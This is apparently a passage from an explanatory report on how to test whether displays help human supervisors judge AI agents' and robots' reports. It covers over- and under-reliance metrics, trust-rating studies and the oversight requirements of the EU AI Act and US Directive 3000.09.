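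Someone must also be able to tell whether each run succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one test set because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Agents looked less well calibrated when those tasks were included, since a wrong answer key can make a correct and confident answer count as overconfidence.

The greatest weakness of a record is that the supervisor's next task may differ from the past tasks it covers. Changing only the wording of the instructions affected how several of the tested models performed. A new model version, a different set of tools or a changed database can also make the record out of date. Rabanser and colleagues tested only two sets of tasks, and connected the models to their tools in only one way for each. They recommend repeating the tests over time, and warn that developers could improve their scores without fixing the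 underlying faults.

Software could also use the record to correct the agent's estimates. For the repairs by GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the corrected estimates would almost always be close to the average of 35%, because the original estimates barely separated good repairs from bad.

A supervisor could have the agent do an unfamiliar task several times and compare the results. Disagreement would be a useful warning, though agreement would be weaker evidence that the results are right, because runs of the same model can share a mistake. She would need a safe copy of the system to repeat a task that issues a refund or deletes a file.

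## Testing whether a display helps, and what the rules require

A developer who adds "77% chance of arrival by minute 15" to the commander's screen might find that operators trust the robots more. This is an improvement only if they had trusted the robots too little. If they were already accepting too many wrong reports, more trust could make their decisions worse.

### Three groups and 100 reports

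Suppose three groups of supervisors judge the same 100 reports, 80 of which are right, and each group uses a different display. A decision is correct if the supervisor accepts a right report or rejects a wrong one.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted (of 80) | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong reports accepted (of 20) | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 84 | 75 |

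Group B makes better decisions than group A, even though group A accepts every report and so appears to trust the system most. If a new display made group B's supervisors behave like group A's, they would accept 100 reports instead of 80 and make 4 fewer correct decisions. If it did the same for group C's supervisors, they would accept 100 instead of 65 and make 5 more correct decisions.

Of the 100 reports, 80 are right and Group B accepts 80, but the matching totals are little evidence that the group can tell right reports from wrong ones. Someone who accepted 80 at random would on average accept 64 right reports and 16 wrong ones, and make only 68 correct decisions.

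A test therefore needs two separate rates. The first is the share of right reports that supervisors accept, which under-reliance lowers. It is 100% in group A, 90% in B and 75% in C. The second is the share of wrong reports they reject, which over-reliance lowers. It is 0% in A, 60% in B and 75% in C. Together the rates give *d′*, a measure of how well supervisors tell right reports from wrong ones, which is about 1.5 for B and 1.3 for C. So C's supervisors reject more wrong reports than B's because they are more cautious, not because they are better at recognising them.

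The results also need to be compared with how the machine and the supervisors would each do alone. The machine alone would be right 80 times, so C's supervisors make things worse. If supervisors without the reports would decide correctly 70 times, all three displays look like improvements on the person alone. In the dot experiments, people with the aid likewise did better than they had alone but worse than the aid.

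Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With the earlier losses of 90 units for accepting a wrong report and 10 for overriding a right one, group A loses 1,800 units, B loses 800 and C loses 650. Group C, the most cautious, now does best, and a supervisor who rejected every report would do as well as group B. Testers should therefore agree on the losses before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever score favours their display.

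A test should also measure time and workload. If B's supervisors spend 10 seconds longer on each report than A's, they spend nearly 17 more minutes in total to make 4 more correct decisions. Testers can find out how much that extra attention takes away from other work by giving supervisors a second task at the same time and counting what they miss. Without a second task, testers would have overlooked the main drawback of the heartbeat display in the simulated car.

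### What trust ratings add

A commander may accept a forecast because they believe it or because they have no time to check it. These cases need different remedies, but records of accepted and rejected forecasts don't distinguish them. Trust ratings can help tell them apart. They may also give early warning of disuse, since people who dislike a display may follow it in a laboratory but switch it off at work.

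But the ratings are less precise than they look. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK each rate 15 AI predictions about skin lesions for how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how likely it was to be accurate. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants may have barely distinguished between them. Telling people about the system's limitations, such as that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change its prediction, affected their ratings of individual predictions. The researchers found no reliable effect on answers to a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole once they allowed for differences between participants, such as their general willingness to trust AI.

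Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that participants' trust matched the system's performance more closely as they worked through the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. A test of whether people learn from experience needs to include feedback on when the system was wrong.

Most trust questionnaires come after a session, when trust may already have changed several times. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tried to measure trust as people worked. In a simulated search for tornado survivors, 28 participants supervised four or eight drones in 12-minute missions. Software recommended flight paths, switching every three minutes between good recommendations and poor ones that could send a drone through smoke or out of the search area.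 Nobody told the participants about the switches, and only 15 reported noticing a difference in quality.

Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 and could raise or lower the rating at any time by pressing a key. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, but participants ignored it so often that the researchers had to remind them aloud. These reminders may have added to the participants' workload.

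At higher ratings, participants did more often accept recommendations without reading them. But they read 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding and accepted only 23 sets unread, so there was little blind acceptance to predict. The statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent. There was a real but small difference in ratings in the first three minutes, which averaged 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor.

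Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission success. One possible reason is that participants read most recommendations and accepted good ones well over twice as often as poor ones, whatever they felt about the software. Another is a flaw in the simulation, which started each recommended path where the drone had been when the software computed it. If the supervisor accepted late, the drone first flew back to that point. A "good" recommendation therefore got worse as it aged, and rejecting an old one could be sensible.

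### Are trust and reliance measured separately?

Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in much the same way. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy an AI system is and count how often people follow it. Some call the result trust and others call it reliance.

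The objection is sound for studies that record only what people accept. If acceptance rises in such a study, people may have believed the reports more or had less time to question them, so the data don't justify calling the result "trust". The objection doesn't apply to the study by Hartzler and colleagues, which recorded ratings and actions separately. But separate ratings only partly solve the problem if participants rate trust and accuracy almost identically.

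A developer can test whether a display helps by measuring how often supervisors accept correct reports and how often they accept wrong ones. For this purpose, those two rates matter more than whether the behavior is called trust, and measuring them doesn't require a definition of trust.

Benk and Sokol's larger objection is harder to answer. They argue that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems, where people know the options, the goals and what would count as a correct answer, but is misleading in "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown. In their example, a hiker's AI tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. That path has no trees for shelter, and in a storm the hiker slips and is injured. The tool deserved trust about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for choosing a path.

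Predicting an arrival time is close to a small-world problem, because the robot either arrives by minute 15 or it doesn't. The forecast doesn't cover whether the checkpoint is still the right destination, so a commander could correctly accept three accurate forecasts for a place that everybody has left. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that it is difficult to judge decisions by their process, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They don't offer a measure to replace the current ones. Until one exists, testers could include a few missions where every report is right but the plan is wrong, and record whether the supervisor notices.

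### A sound test

A fair test randomly assigns trained operators to the old display or the new one and gives them all the same missions. A third group could see the new display with its percentages shuffled at random. If the shuffled percentages change decisions as much as the real ones do, people are reacting to the presence of a number and not to its content. In the study with randomly chosen confidence reports, people followed the reports even though they carried no information.

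The error rate in the test should be close to the one operators will meet in practice. People may be less alert when one report in 20 is wrong than when half are. But if errors are rare, the test will provide little data on how operators respond to them. Suppose each group has 20 operators, who each judge 50 reports in each of four sessions, and 5% of the reports are wrong. Each group then judges 4,000 reports, but only 200 of them are wrong, or 10 per operator.

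Suppose 20 operators use an old display, 20 use a new one, and each judges 10 wrong reports. Those with the old display reject 40% of the reports, and those with the new one reject 55%. If all 400 decisions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 4.9 percentage points, and the difference would be statistically significant. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If they have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.7, to 8.3 points, and the difference is no longer significant. Adding operators would reduce the standard error more than collecting additional decisions from the same ones.

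Participants should know that the system can fail, as they would from its manual, but not when or how. The faults should include some that the display wasn't designed to catch, such as an old position that the robot keeps resending with a new timestamp, or an outdated map that all three robots share. In at least one session, the stated probability should be too high. Testers should analyse the first fault each operator encounters separately, because she will probably watch more closely after it.

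Sessions must be long enough for the operators' attention to decline. Tests with 12-minute missions can't show how operators behave after weeks of good reports. Where a long trial is too expensive, the developer could release the display to a few teams and log every report, decision and outcome. The log will contain few outcomes for reports that operators overrode, so it can't replace a simulation, where testers know the truth about every report.

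### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product under Annex I. Articles 13 to 15 cover what information people get about such a system, how they oversee it and how accurate it must be.

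Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which has the text as amended to July 2026, the instructions must state the accuracy against which the provider tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. An overall figure would probably not be enough if forecasts were much poorer on wet ground. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps users interpret the output. The article does not specifically require a display to show a probability or the age of the data beside each number.

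Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (paragraph 4; European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

In the simulated flying task, explaining these errors to students only partly prevented them, which suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. The passage also covers only over-reliance, so a display that led supervisors to reject most correct reports would not conflict with it, but might conflict with the duty to enable correct interpretation.

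Biometric identification has a stronger safeguard. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for police and border work, among others. Separate verification is important because working in pairs did not protect the students in the flying task.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", as quoted in DATUREX's *Art. 15 AI Act*, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests demonstrating compliance by documenting the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and by testing it under difficult conditions. These measures assess only the system, so it could meet them even if its supervisors accepted every wrong report.

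Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, which include human oversight. None of the three articles expressly requires a test with operators, though a regulator could reasonably read Article 9 as calling for one. The Act sets no minimum for how many wrong reports operators must catch.

### Which robots the Act covers, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

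The same amendment removed machinery, which probably includes most ground robots, from the products that the Act regulates directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Future rules on AI safety components in civil aviation, including drones, must take the Act's requirements into account.

These rules may not apply to software that forecasts arrival times. Under the amendment, an AI system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. Software that stops a robot in front of a pedestrian would qualify, but software that predicts when a parcel will arrive probably would not, even if a commander later used the same prediction to judge whether medicine would arrive in time.

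The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, in a clause that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. A robot sold to both armies and fire services is therefore not exempt in its civilian use.

### What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in January 2023, sets policy for autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version, which may have been revised since, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't specify whether the feedback must include how old a measurement is or how likely it is to be wrong.

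The directive is more explicit than the EU Act about realistic testing. It requires realistic operational tests, which US law defines as field tests of whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Operators therefore take part, but the directive doesn't require testers to report how often operators accept correct reports and reject wrong ones. A weapon that worked well could pass without any trial in which its reports were wrong.

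The 2023 directive also excludes unarmed platforms. Neither it nor the EU Act would cover an unarmed robot built only to carry medicine for an army, so a buyer who wants evidence that commanders can judge the robot's reports would have to require the test in the contract.
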